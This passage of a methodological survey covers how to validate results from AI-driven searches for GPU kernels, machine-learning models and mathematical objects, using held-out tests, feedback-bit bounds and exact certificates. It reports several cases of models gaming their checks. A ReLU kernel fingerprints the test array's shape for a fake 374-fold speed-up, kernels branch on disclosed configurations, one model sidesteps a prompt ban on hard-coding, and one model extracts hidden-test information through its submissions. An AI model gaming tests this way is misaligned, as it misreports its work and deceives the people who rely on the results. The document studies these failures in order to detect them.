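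Gallego repeated three of the Opus 4.7 runs once each to see how much the results depended on luck. In sumcheck, the held-out speed-up was again 0.89, but the new kernel had no branch for d = 2. Instead, it sped up multiplication only in the number system that the measured configurations used. In the binary multiplication task, all ten new candidates were slower than the starting kernel, so there was no win to test. The third run had originally produced a win that transferred cleanly, and the repeat did too, with almost the same speed. The sumcheck result shows that a rerun can produce the same weakness by a different route, so removing one suspicious branch and searching again may not fix the problem.

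Timing errors matter for the smallest differences. In Metal-Sci, two of the heat-flow runs ended with the starting kernel still in place. Its held-out speed-up over itself should have been 1, but the measured values were 0.86 and 0.82. A kernel at 0.94 is therefore not clearly slower than the start, though an error of that size could not explain a fall from 2.95 to 0.23. Timings in the cryptography tasks were steadier. When Gallego repeated the search-score measurement on four starting kernels, three varied by less than 1% and one by about 10%.

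Assigning the causes also took some judgement. A language model, Claude Fable 5, did this under written rules that required it to cite the code responsible, and software checked that the cited code and numbers existed. A second language model graded 21 cases without seeing the first set of grades. It agreed on the exact cause in 15 and on whether the case was benign in 18. Two of the disputed cases were kernels by Opus 4.7 with held-out speed-ups of 0.94 and 0.97, which the second model attributed to noise. The heat-flow timings make that plausible. Neither model classed any of the large failures as benign.

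### Hiding the held-out case

Gallego used the accidental disclosures to test whether secrecy helps. All three models repeated the three affected tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with every mention of the held-out configuration removed and nothing else changed. This made 18 new runs.

With the original descriptions, four of the nine winners contained a branch for the disclosed configuration. None of those four model-and-task pairs produced such a branch once the mentions of the configuration were removed, so disclosure clearly prompted the branches.

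Removing the mentions did not lower the overall pass rate, though. Seven of nine winners passed the gate with disclosure, and eight of nine passed without it. In the hashing task, the held-out hash function uses the same core computation as the measured one, so a kernel that is fast on one is fast on the other, and the special branch was unnecessary. Disclosure matters more when the held-out case needs different arithmetic. One task came from Kyber, an encryption scheme with the modulus 3,329, and the held-out configuration used 8,380,417, the modulus of a related signature scheme, Dilithium. With both moduli disclosed, GPT-5.5 achieved a held-out speed-up of 2.31. With only 3,329 disclosed, it tuned its kernel for that modulus, and its held-out speed-up was 0.68.

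That pair of runs shows how a leak can hide a failure, but is weak evidence of how often this happens. On the same task, the other two models failed with the disclosure and passed without it. With one run per condition, chance could account for any single change between pass and fail. The disappearance of all four branches is more certain, because anyone can see it in the code.

Secrecy also has a limit, because hiding a case does not help if the generator can guess it from a short public list. In a task based on hash-based digital signatures, the measured configurations used 16-byte values and the held-out one used 32-byte values. Even after Gallego removed every mention of 32 bytes, GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for that width, evidently because it is the standard in SPHINCS+, a published signature scheme. The branch did no harm in this run, because GPT-5.5 had tuned the code for every width and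 the 21-fold speed-up carried over. But a kernel that worked well only at 16 and 32 bytes would also have passed.

### Choosing the held-out cases

What the gate can catch depends on which cases are held out. The first precaution is to make sure the held-out values don't appear in anything the generator will read. For the repeated runs, Gallego automated this with a program that searched the task descriptions for a list of forbidden values and confirmed that none appeared.

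The values should be hard to guess. Public standards usually allow only a few moduli or hash widths, so a model can write a branch for each. Problem sizes offer far more choice, as long as the user avoids obvious ones such as powers of two, which both programmers and language models favour. GPT-5.5 tuned two of its scientific kernels for powers of two, and according to Gallego, the held-out test caught them only because it used grids with sides of 1,536 and 192, which are not powers of two. Less unusual sizes can easily fail. In the sampling task, the held-out size of 24 dimensions caught Opus 4.7 but not GPT-5.5, which had prepared versions for 8, 16, 24 and 32. A size drawn at random from tens of thousands of possibilities would be safer, and Gallego proves a bound on how much a program can gain in that case by treating individual values as special cases.

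An unguessable size doesn't protect against a strategy fitted to the data, because such a strategy doesn't need to recognise the test case. Catching it requires data with different statistics, such as the uneven bucket numbers. Gallego found two other kinds of test case useful. Cases that use the same code more heavily exposed the overfilled memory in the binary multiplication task, and cases that run arithmetic the search never ran exposed the wrong constant.

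A held-out test that changes everything about the input at once can let a bad candidate through. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels from seven models on the KernelBench problems, without a search loop. One problem was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The benchmark's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the right output was always the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has the same shape as the benchmark's test array. If so, it returns the input untouched, for a reported speed-up of 374 times. For any other shape, it computes ReLU properly, so a test that changed both the shape and the values would not catch the fault.

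A held-out array with a new shape would not expose this kernel, even if it contained negative numbers, because the kernel would switch to its correct branch. The test has to keep the shape and change the values. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did this with four versions of each input: the original, one multiplied by 3, one multiplied by 0.01 and one with its signs reversed. Reversing the signs caught the most failures. On the simplest of the three groups of problems, adding these tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17. Catching both kinds of shortcut takes at least two held-out cases, one that changes only the size and one that changes only the data.

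The two research teams disagree about whether tuning for a size is a fault. Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept the shapes fixed because GPU programmers normally write kernels for known sizes. Gallego considers a kernel that is fast only at the measured sizes a failure. Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different claims. If a company will run a kernel on one size of array for years, it needs a program tuned for that size, and a test on a held-out size would wrongly reject it. If the claim is a faster Fourier transform, the same tuning makes the claim false. The user should therefore write down the range of cases that the claim covers and draw the held-out cases from that range.

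The gate must also measure the quantity in the claim. Gallego found nine kernels that were tuned for the measured case. All nine gave correct output on the held-out configuration, but eight measured slower there than the starting kernel, and the ninth was only 1% faster. A held-out test that checked only correctness would have passed all nine, including one that ran at less than a quarter of the starting kernel's speed. The tests in KernelBench-Verified have this gap, because they check output on the altered inputs but time each kernel only on the original ones. They would not detect a kernel that became slow when its data became uneven.

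For a claim about speed, the user should time the starting program and the final candidate in the same session and repeat both measurements. Gallego found that held-out speeds, as a share of the chip's limit, could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on the chip's temperature and cache contents. The user should also check in advance that the starting program runs well below the hardware limit on the held-out case. Otherwise, a good candidate may fail for the same reason as the two benign ones.

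Forbidding fingerprinting in the prompt is a poor substitute for these measures. The sumcheck instructions prohibited hard-coding configuration values. Opus 4.7 complied by writing a kernel that reads d at run time, but the kernel then branches on the value. When a rule prohibits one way of writing code, a model can get the same effect by writing it differently.

Scanning the final program's text for conditions that test a size or setting is more useful and takes seconds. Gallego reports that this flags every winner that used an explicit condition to favour the measured or disclosed configurations. It would also flag some legitimate programs, such as Opus 4.7's program for a cryptographic hash, which has a branch for each permitted width and tunes them all equally. It would miss both the overfilled memory and the wrong constant. A hit is therefore a reason to run more held-out cases on the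 branches that the search never measured.

Hidden tests with altered values still miss some shortcuts. After their corrections, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had 453 kernels that ran faster than PyTorch. Two language models read the code, and both flagged the same six kernels. Inspection showed that two of the six were ordinary tuning for a known size, while the other four exploited the test inputs in ways that the altered values did not reveal. The original prompts had included the code that generated those inputs. When the researchers removed that code and the test dimensions from the prompts and had the kernels written again, the four exploits disappeared. They also warn that their four alterations are fixed and public, so a model could learn to expect them. A model told which hidden tests it had failed could also adjust its kernel to pass them without fixing the fault, they add.

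## Limiting what the search learns from the test set

A held-out case can reliably be used for one test at the end of a search. Many users need more than one test, because a long search depends on feedback and good test cases can be scarce. They can reuse the same test set, but each answer from the checker shapes the next candidate, so the scores gradually become weaker evidence. How quickly this happens depends on how many answers the checker gives, how detailed they are and how many test cases it uses.

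### How a test set wears out

A score on fresh test cases is a fair estimate because the generator had no information about those cases when it wrote the candidate. Once the checker reports the score, the generator has some information about them when it writes the next candidate.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the problem with an attack on machine-learning competitions, such as those on the website Kaggle. The host keeps the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions secret and tells entrants what share they got wrong. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that by luck got slightly fewer than half the answers wrong, and combines them by majority vote on each question. The vote adds up their small advantages over chance.

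The experiment had 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The combined entry appeared to do much better than chance on those 4,000, but it did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

The false gain is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of scored questions, so four times as many entries double it. The attack works as long as the reported score is accurate to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to prevent the attack.

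Testing many candidates is a much smaller problem if they are all listed in advance, because the standard correction for multiple tests then applies. That correction fails when each candidate depends on earlier results. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this adaptive case. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gave a simple argument that covers most search loops. If all the results so far fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible sets of results, so the search can continue in at most 2^k ways. If each of these has at most a probability β of producing a misleading result, the overall probability is at most 2^k · β.

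### The price of each bit

Gallego turns this argument into a formula for search loops. Suppose the user draws N test cases independently from the full range of cases the claim covers. A candidate gets a payoff on each case, such as its speed as a fraction of the chip's limit. Its measured score is its average payoff on the N cases, and its true score is its average payoff over the full range. The user wants a margin r such that the true score is unlikely to be more than r below the measured one.

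The derivation has three steps:

1. **Count the candidates.** Imagine listing, before drawing the test cases, what the generator would write after every possible sequence of answers. With ten yes-or-no answers, there is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates, four possible third candidates and so on, up to 512 possible tenth candidates. With the starting program, that makes 1,024. For k bits of feedback in total, the list never exceeds 2^(k+1).
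2. **Bound the error for each one.** Every candidate on the list is independent of the test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, therefore applies. The probability that a given candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²), where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs.
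3. **Add the probabilities.** The chance that at least one candidate on the list has such an error is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 2^(k+1) · exp(−2Nr²/B²). This step is called a union bound.

Setting that sum equal to β, the risk the user will accept, and solving for r gives:

    r = B · √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

A real search follows one path through the list, so the guarantee covers every candidate it tests. If the generator makes random choices, the argument applies to each possible set of choices, and so to all of them together. The guarantee holds however capable the generator is, even if it picks candidates to exploit the test.

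Gallego applies the formula with β = 0.05 to a ten-round search on three configurations, the number used in the GPU experiments. If the checker returns only a yes or no in each round, k is 10 and r is about 1.33B. This margin is wider than the whole range of payoffs, so it certifies nothing. The actual checker returned three speeds per round. Counting each speed as a 64-bit number gives k = 1,920 and r of about 14.9B.

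The formula also gives the number of test cases needed for a chosen margin. The first and third rows below are Gallego's figures, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Feedback during the search | Total bits (k) | Test cases needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 yes-or-no answers | 10 | about 530 |
| 10 rounds, three speeds each, rounded to 16 levels | 120 | about 4,300 |
| 10 rounds, three speeds each, as 64-bit numbers | 1,920 | about 67,000 |
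| 1,000 yes-or-no answers | 1,000 | about 35,000 |

If the user had listed 1,000 candidates in advance, about 500 test cases would be enough. The other 34,500 in the last row are needed because each answer can influence the next candidate.

The figure of 67,000 is pessimistic because the formula counts all the information the feedback could carry, and most digits of a measured speed are noise. The user can't easily tell which digits are harmless, so it is simpler to round the speeds before the generator receives them. Rounding reduces the requirement by a factor of 15.

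### Answering only when the score improves

A checker can also reveal less by publishing no new score for most candidates. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, keeps track of the lowest published error. If a new candidate beats that error by a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the candidate's error, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old error, so the entrant doesn't learn whether the candidate came close.

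With a step of one percentage point, the published error can fall at most about 100 times, however many entries arrive. The full history of answers can therefore be described briefly by listing when each fall happened and the new value. Blum and Hardt use this to show that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of entries and n is the size of the test set. If the number of entries rises from 100 to 10,000, this bound grows by about a quarter, while the false gain from the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard can grow tenfold.

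The Ladder's drawback is that it ignores real improvements smaller than the step. This did little harm when Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid entries from 200 teams, using a version that sets the step by a statistical test. A few entries in the top ten changed places, but the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The guarantee weakens if one person can submit from several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem arises when a user runs ten searches against one test set and lets each build on the others' results.

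Dwork and colleagues offer a different method, Thresholdout, for users who have a second set of data that the search may examine freely. Thresholdout compares a candidate's average score on the open data with its average on the protected data, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two are close, it returns only the open score, which the search could have computed anyway. If they are far apart, it returns the protected score with noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of protected scores, it stops answering. Candidates that do equally well on both sets reveal very little about the protected data, so the search can test an enormous number of them. A research loop could copy this arrangement by giving the generator detailed scores on development cases and using the protected cases only to confirm them.

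Even a bare decision to keep or reject a candidate gives the search some information about the test set. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) accounts for this in AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves. Its method, REUSE, tells the agent only whether each change was accepted, and divides the permitted risk of error among all possible histories of these decisions.

### An attack that uses one bit at a time

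The formula for r allows for the worst possible search. Gallego constructs a search that exploits yes-or-no answers about as well as the formula permits, so a better proof could reduce the margin only by a constant factor.

The attack needs programs that can recognise what kind of test case they are running on. Suppose a program can sort cases into m equally common groups, for example by problem size, and can do better than a neutral program by an amount σ on some groups and worse by σ on others. The search then proceeds as follows:

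1. It arranges the groups in pairs.
2. For each pair, it submits a program that does better on the first group and worse on the second, and asks whether this scores at least as high as the neutral program. The answer reveals which of the two groups has more cases in the test set.
3. After m/2 questions, it writes a final program that does better on the larger group of every pair and worse on the smaller one.

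Across all cases, the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the final program is no better than the neutral one. But its average score on the test set is higher than the neutral program's by at least (σ/8) · √(m/N). The attack uses k = m/2 bits, so this false gain grows with √(k/N), as r does.

In Gallego's simulation, six yes-or-no answers are enough to add 14 points on a 100-point scale, with 48 test cases, 12 groups and the largest possible σ (half of B). For the same values and β = 0.05, the guarantee's formula gives a margin of 29 points, about twice what the attack adds.

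The attack compares every program with one fixed reference, while an ordinary search loop compares each new program with the current best. This difference offers little protection in practice, because a checker that reports scores reveals the results of both kinds of comparison. Exploiting the test set was even easier in the GPU searches, because their three configurations never changed and a kernel could identify each one exactly. The false gain could therefore be as large as the payoff range.

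Gallego also proves an upper bound on the false gain, which supports the earlier advice to draw held-out sizes at random from a very large range. If a program treats at most L individual values as special cases, its expected false gain is at most 2σL · √(μ/N), where μ is the probability of the most likely value and N is the number of test cases. For example, if the Kyber test cases differed in size instead of modulus and there were about 100,000 possible sizes, a program with 128 special cases would gain at most 0.018σ on 2,048 test cases. The attack gains about 0.14σ when it can recognise 128 equally common groups.

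This protection works only against programs that name individual values. A program can also test whether a size falls within a range, and a few ranges can cover every possible size. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, range-based attacks produced more than 40 times the false gain of single-value attacks.

### Research agents with larger test sets

Real searches may be far from the worst case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested AI agents on eight machine-learning tasks, including predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. In each task, an agent based on Claude Opus repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and submitted it for scoring on a validation set whose examples the agent could not see. These sets contained 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens for the language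 model. A separate holdout set, which gave the agent no feedback, showed how well the models really did.

Bertran and colleagues ran each task three times with full numerical scores and three times with one-bit feedback, which told the agent only whether a model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, the one-bit agents did as well on the holdout set as those with full scores, or slightly better. The researchers suggest that the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, and that a yes or no is enough to tell these apart.

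One-bit feedback also allows a much tighter guarantee. Before starting, the researchers limited each search to 50 submissions and 7 improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so by the seventh improvement, the agent has learned only which 6 of the other 49 submissions were also improvements. There are about 14 million possibilities, compared with about 560 trillion for 49 unrestricted yes-or-no answers.

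For 5,000 validation examples, this gives a margin of ±2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and ±4.7 at the seventh. All seven margins hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. A sharper inequality narrows them when accuracy is far from 50%. For an image classifier with 94% accuracy, the final interval runs from 2.5 points below the measured value to 2.0 above. On the five classification tasks, the actual differences between validation and holdout accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points. Some later intervals did not overlap earlier ones, which confirms that the agents had made real progress.

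Full scores would have made the margin r much larger. An accuracy measured on 5,000 examples has 5,001 possible values, or about 12.3 bits, so 50 such scores make r about 21 points. The limit on improvements is just as useful in longer searches. A search with 1,000 yes-or-no answers needs about 35,000 test cases for a margin of 10 points, but only about 2,000 if it must stop after seven improvements. The user has to set both limits in advance, because choosing them after seeing the results invalidates the guarantee.

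### Reproducing a result from a short description

Bertran and colleagues then asked why the agents with full scores had not overfitted either. They suspected that good strategies are short. A strategy that can be described in a few words can't contain much information about individual validation examples.

To test this, the researchers had a second agent read the record of a search and describe the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent received only that description, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the validation set or the original program. They did this for all 41 models that had set a new best score during the searches, and in 38 cases the third agent's model came within 5% of the original's validation score or beat it. On the six tasks where they also tried giving the agent no description, it did only about as well as the first attempt in the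 original search.

One description condensed about 30 design choices for a language model into shorthand such as "12L 768" for 12 layers of width 768. It still worked when cut to 16 tokens, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens.

The 5% criterion is lenient. If the original classifier was 94% accurate, a copy with 89.3% accuracy would pass. The mathematical guarantee for a 32-token description is also weak, with a margin of about 20 percentage points for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally plausible. The bound also applies only to the reproduced model, so the case that the original strategies were sound depends mainly on the experiments.

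The same procedure can detect overfitting. The researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them their sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy. On several tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, which rewards memorisation. The agents began training on the validation data. Of 102 models that set a new best score, 38 scored more than 10% better on validation than on the holdout set.

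Fresh agents then tried to reproduce all 102 models from descriptions of up to 128 tokens, without access to the validation data. The test flagged a model if its validation score was more than 5% better than the copy's. It flagged all 38 overfitted models (100% sensitivity) and 6 of the other 64 (91% specificity).

This could be a useful check when there are no spare test cases, but the experiment was an easy test of it because the agents had trained directly on the validation examples, which the copies could not do. A short description might still pass on milder overfitting. The 100% figure is also less certain than it looks, because the 102 models came from only eight tasks and models from the same search have much in common.

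### Why the two experiments came out differently

In Gallego's GPU searches, 30% of the wins failed on a new configuration, while Bertran and colleagues found almost no overfitting under normal conditions. The most important difference is the number of test cases. When there are three configurations, the search can tailor a program to all of them. With 5,000 cases and 50 yes-or-no answers, the one-bit attack would add about 4 points at the rate seen in Gallego's simulations, even with the largest possible σ.

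Another difference is that Gallego's models received a speed for each configuration, and their kernels could detect which configuration was running. The machine-learning agents received only a single overall result and no validation examples. A classifier could in principle sort images into groups and carry out the one-bit attack, but it would need code that serves no other purpose, whereas it is normal for a GPU kernel to have a branch for a particular size.

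A short description is not enough protection by itself, because it rules out memorising thousands of examples but can easily hold the settings of three examples. The sumcheck kernel's shortcut for d = 2, for instance, fits easily into 32 tokens. A fresh agent given that description would probably write the same branch and get the same high score, so the shortcut would pass the reproduction test.

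Many searches fall between these extremes. Bérczi's first test set had 71 singularities. Even if they had been a random sample and the search had received only 50 yes-or-no answers, r would have been 0.52B, about half the payoff range. A user in this position can still use the score to guide the search, but has to support the claim another way.

Two recent papers give further reasons for caution with large test sets. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that, for benchmarks that combine several tasks, revealing more than an overall score raises the number of test cases needed. It also reports deliberate attacks on four sets of language-model results. On one of them, Open LLM, the attacker came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in at least 61% of 250 trials. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), agents designed training data for language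 models. Their strategies kept improving on the benchmarks used during the research, but the gains on held-out benchmarks varied. The paper recommends measuring held-out performance throughout such a project, though those measurements remain independent only if neither the agent nor the user acts on them.

### What counting bits cannot cover

The count is valid only if the generator learns about the test cases only from the checker's answers. A language model may have memorised a public benchmark during training. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, because the agents improved gradually, but they can't rule it out. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its submissions to extract information about hidden tests, which a count of the official feedback would not have included.

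The margin r also applies only to cases like those in the test set. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro's bucket-sum kernel on a million evenly spread inputs would have measured its speed on such inputs very precisely, but would not have revealed the slowdown on uneven data.

More test cases don't help either if the score measures the wrong thing. The cache-eviction policies that kept every token would probably have scored high on any number of new texts from the same benchmark.

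## Rechecking computed objects exactly

If a search returns a particular polynomial, network or set of points, and the claim concerns only that object, a program can often determine whether the claim is true by computing with the object itself, without a test set. Repeated use doesn't make this check less reliable, because it contains no sample of cases that the search could overfit.

### Gaps between sample points

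Suppose a candidate must be a function that is positive for every x from 0 to 1, and the checker evaluates it only at multiples of 0.1. Consider this candidate:

    f(x) = (x − 0.45)² − 0.002

The candidate's value is 0.0025 − 0.002 = 0.0005 at the nearest grid points, 0.4 and 0.5, and larger at the other nine, so it passes. But at 0.45 its value is −0.002.

Algebra reveals the dip without sampling. Expanding the square gives x² − 0.9x + 0.2005, whose discriminant (b² − 4ac) is 0.81 − 0.802 = 0.008. Because the discriminant is positive, the function has two real roots, at about 0.405 and 0.495, and it is negative between them. That interval covers almost nine tenths of the gap between the two grid points.

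A finer grid can still miss a dip below zero if the dip is narrow enough. With a spacing of 0.01, the function (x − 0.455)² − 0.00002 is positive at every grid point and negative at 0.455. A search will find such functions if breaking the constraint raises the score, even though few functions chosen at random would dip in just the right place. AlphaEvolve exploited this loophole in some of the runs that Georgiev and colleagues describe. For a polynomial in one variable, the remedy is to use Sturm's theorem to count the roots in an interval by exact arithmetic on the coefficients.

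A common way to prove that an expression in several variables is positive is to rewrite it as a sum of squares. For example, 2x² + 4xy + 5y² equals 2(x + y)² + 3y². Both multipliers, 2 and 3, are positive, so the expression is positive unless x and y are both zero. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses this method in a search for control programs, each of which must come with a mathematical guarantee. The checker completes the squares in exact fractions and rejects the candidate if any multiplier is zero or negative. The check takes milliseconds, so it can run inside the search loop on the simpler, linear problems. On a harder problem involving rotations, the loop uses ordinary arithmetic, and the exact check runs afterwards on every winner that counts towards the results.

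### Fractions and intervals

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes to about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a checker that requires a result above zero will wrongly pass it. Rational arithmetic stores each number as a ratio of two whole numbers of any length and gives exactly 0.

Rational arithmetic is too slow for most searches, so researchers usually search in floating-point, round the best result to fractions and check the rounded version. The final claim is about that rounded version. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) follows this procedure. The exponent, written ω, describes how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program that runs for about five hours on one GPU and returns an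 upper bound on ω. A separate program rounds the final solution to fractions and recomputes everything from them. The calculation includes logarithms, which are generally irrational, so the program replaces each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever makes the constraint harder to satisfy.

Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper limit for every quantity in a calculation, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For x between 0.44 and 0.46, x − 0.45 lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and its square between 0 and 0.0001. The function f above therefore lies between −0.002 and −0.0019, which proves that it is negative throughout that range. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the limits for f are −0.002 and 0.0005, which don't determine its sign, so the program has to divide the range into smaller pieces. If the sign of f is still undetermined on some pieces when time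 runs out, the check abstains.

Such limits matter most when a claim depends on a very small number. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that set a new record for the noise level at which a standard type of quantum channel can still carry quantum information. The claim is that a certain quantity, measured in bits, is above zero for a candidate quantum state. The floating-point search put the limit at a noise level of about 0.0649671. An exact certifier, written by the previous record holders, then confirmed a level of 0.064966, where the quantity lies between 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.78 × 10⁻⁸ bits. The previous record was 0.064956. The search took 42 minutes, and certification took about 45 minutes of processor time for each endpoint.

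Interval arithmetic bounds the rounding error in a calculation, which extra decimal digits alone do not do. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its check uses 80 decimal digits, and the tested quantity exceeds its target by 0.049. A rounding error that large is very unlikely, but the paper still recommends interval arithmetic for a publishable claim.

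### Identities and near-solutions

The standard way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme that takes seven, and systems such as AlphaEvolve search for similar savings at larger sizes. A candidate is a list of products and a rule for adding them up. In Strassen's scheme, the top-right entry of the answer is the sum of two products, P and Q:

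    P = a11(b12 − b22)
    Q = (a11 + a12)b22
    P + Q = a11b12 − a11b22 + a11b22 + a12b22
          = a11b12 + a12b22

The last line is the correct formula for that entry. Each of the four entries could contain any of the 16 products of an entry of the first matrix with an entry of the second, so the full check compares 64 whole-number coefficients. Since the letters can stand for any numbers, passing the check proves that the scheme works for every pair of matrices.

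A numerical test of a matrix multiplication scheme on random matrices has to allow for rounding error, so a scheme that is only approximately correct can pass. For some matrix sizes, known approximate schemes use fewer multiplications than any known exact scheme and can come as close as desired to the right product without ever reaching it. A search that rewards fewer multiplications will favour these schemes if their error falls within the test's tolerance.

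Ganesan had a similar problem in a search for quantum error-correcting codes, where a code of size 24 was known and the goal was 25. The scoring formula gave partial credit for any error below 1, so an unconfirmed candidate of size 25 with an error of 0.072 outscored the confirmed code of size 24. Ganesan changed the formula to give partial credit only for errors below 0.01, but even a very small error doesn't prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

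Approximate scores are still useful for guiding a search. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and better searches than a count of touching pairs. A search can use such a score as long as the final object must pass an exact check before it is accepted.

That check can be exact even if the object involves irrational or complex numbers. Another of Ganesan's results expresses a quantum state as a sum of ten simple states, while the best previously known sum used twelve. The coefficients involve a complex number z whose fourth power is −1. A program can keep z as a symbol and replace z⁴ with −1 wherever it appears, so it doesn't have to round anything.

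### Trying every input

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the values in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. There are infinitely many lists of numbers to sort, but it is enough to test the lists of 0s and 1s. To see why, suppose a network leaves a larger number ahead of a smaller one. Replace the larger number, and every number at least as large, with 1, and the rest with 0. The comparators will move the new values in the same way, so a 1 will come out ahead of a 0.

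With 31 inputs, there are 2³¹ such lists, or about 2.1 billion. In one of Ganesan's experiments, an AI agent chose this problem and wrote a checker that tries every list in about 15 seconds. A second agent wrote 23 files to try to get invalid networks past the checker, which rejected them all. The search tied the record of 180 comparators, and another agent, which had not seen the original checker, confirmed the result with its own program.

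The closest attempt at a new record had 179 comparators and failed on a single list of 0s and 1s. A test on a million random lists would have had about a 1 in 2,100 chance of including that list.

Exhaustive checks soon become too slow, because each additional input doubles the number of lists. At the same speed, a check for 40 inputs would take about two hours, and one for 50 inputs about three months.

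### Certificates

When there are too many cases to try, a program can often supply a certificate, which is extra data that makes an answer easy to confirm. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), for example, a program must decide whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes every clause true. A clause is a condition such as "x or not y". Engineers use SAT solvers to verify circuits and software.

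Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, built AutoModSAT, which has language models rewrite parts of a solver to make it faster. A faulty rewrite could save time by giving up early and declaring a formula unsatisfiable. AutoModSAT therefore checks the answers in two ways:

- **If the solver finds a satisfying choice of values**, a separate program substitutes them into the original formula and confirms that every clause is true.
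- **If the solver reports that none exists**, it must output a proof in a standard format called DRAT, which an external program, drat-trim, checks step by step.

A short proof shows how the second check works. Take the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The first two together require x to be true, whatever y is, and the last two require x to be false. The proof adds the clause "x" and then derives a contradiction. The checker has to confirm only these two steps, while an exhaustive search would have to try all four combinations of values. For a formula with thousands of variables, the difference can be enormous.

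AutoModSAT discards any solver that fails either check. Sun and colleagues also compared the answers of all the solvers they tested on 435 problems from 11 datasets and found no disagreements. Every assignment and proof passed. But a solver that runs out of time produces no answer to check. On a dataset of knight's tours on chessboards, the new solver finished only about 13 of 56 problems within the 5,000-second limit.

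Certificates can also prove that no better solution exists. Suppose we want to make x + y as large as possible, subject to 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5. The values x = 1 and y = 2 satisfy both limits and give a total of 3. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y cannot exceed 3. This is a small linear program, and every optimal solution to a linear program has a similar certificate. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) describes solvers that find the solution in floating-point arithmetic and then validate its certificate in exact fractions.

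### From one prime to every prime

All these checks settle a claim about one object or a finite set of cases. A claim that a construction works for every size needs a proof, and the finite-field Kakeya results of Georgiev and colleagues show how hard it can be to find one.

A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. Each point has d coordinates, which are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, and arithmetic wraps around at p. The goal is to make the set as small as possible. For a single prime, a program can check every direction. With d = 3 and p = 5, for example, there are only 125 points and 31 directions. But the researchers wanted constructions that work for infinitely many primes, so they used AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode and scored each construction by its average relative size over many large primes.

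In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found several promising constructions. The researchers asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to derive a formula for the size of each and prove it. For one construction, which works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the size is:

    p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

The researchers then compared the formulas with the sizes they had recorded at several primes. For p = 5, one formula and a direct count of the points in the published construction both give 53. A wrong formula would be unlikely to match at several primes, but those matches don't prove that a formula holds for every prime. For one construction, the researchers therefore had another Google system, AlphaProof, translate Deep Think's proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Although the proof was long, this was possible because it was fairly elementary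 and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed.

The four-dimensional construction has this size at most:

    p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2))

The last term is an error of at most some unspecified constant times p^(3/2). In Deep Think's proof, this error comes from elliptic curves, equations whose number of solutions varies irregularly from one prime to the next, so there was no exact formula to compare with the recorded sizes. Any finite list of sizes is consistent with the error term if the constant is large enough, so comparing the sizes with the estimate could not have exposed a mistake. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand. They did the same in five dimensions, where the error term is O(p^(5/2)).

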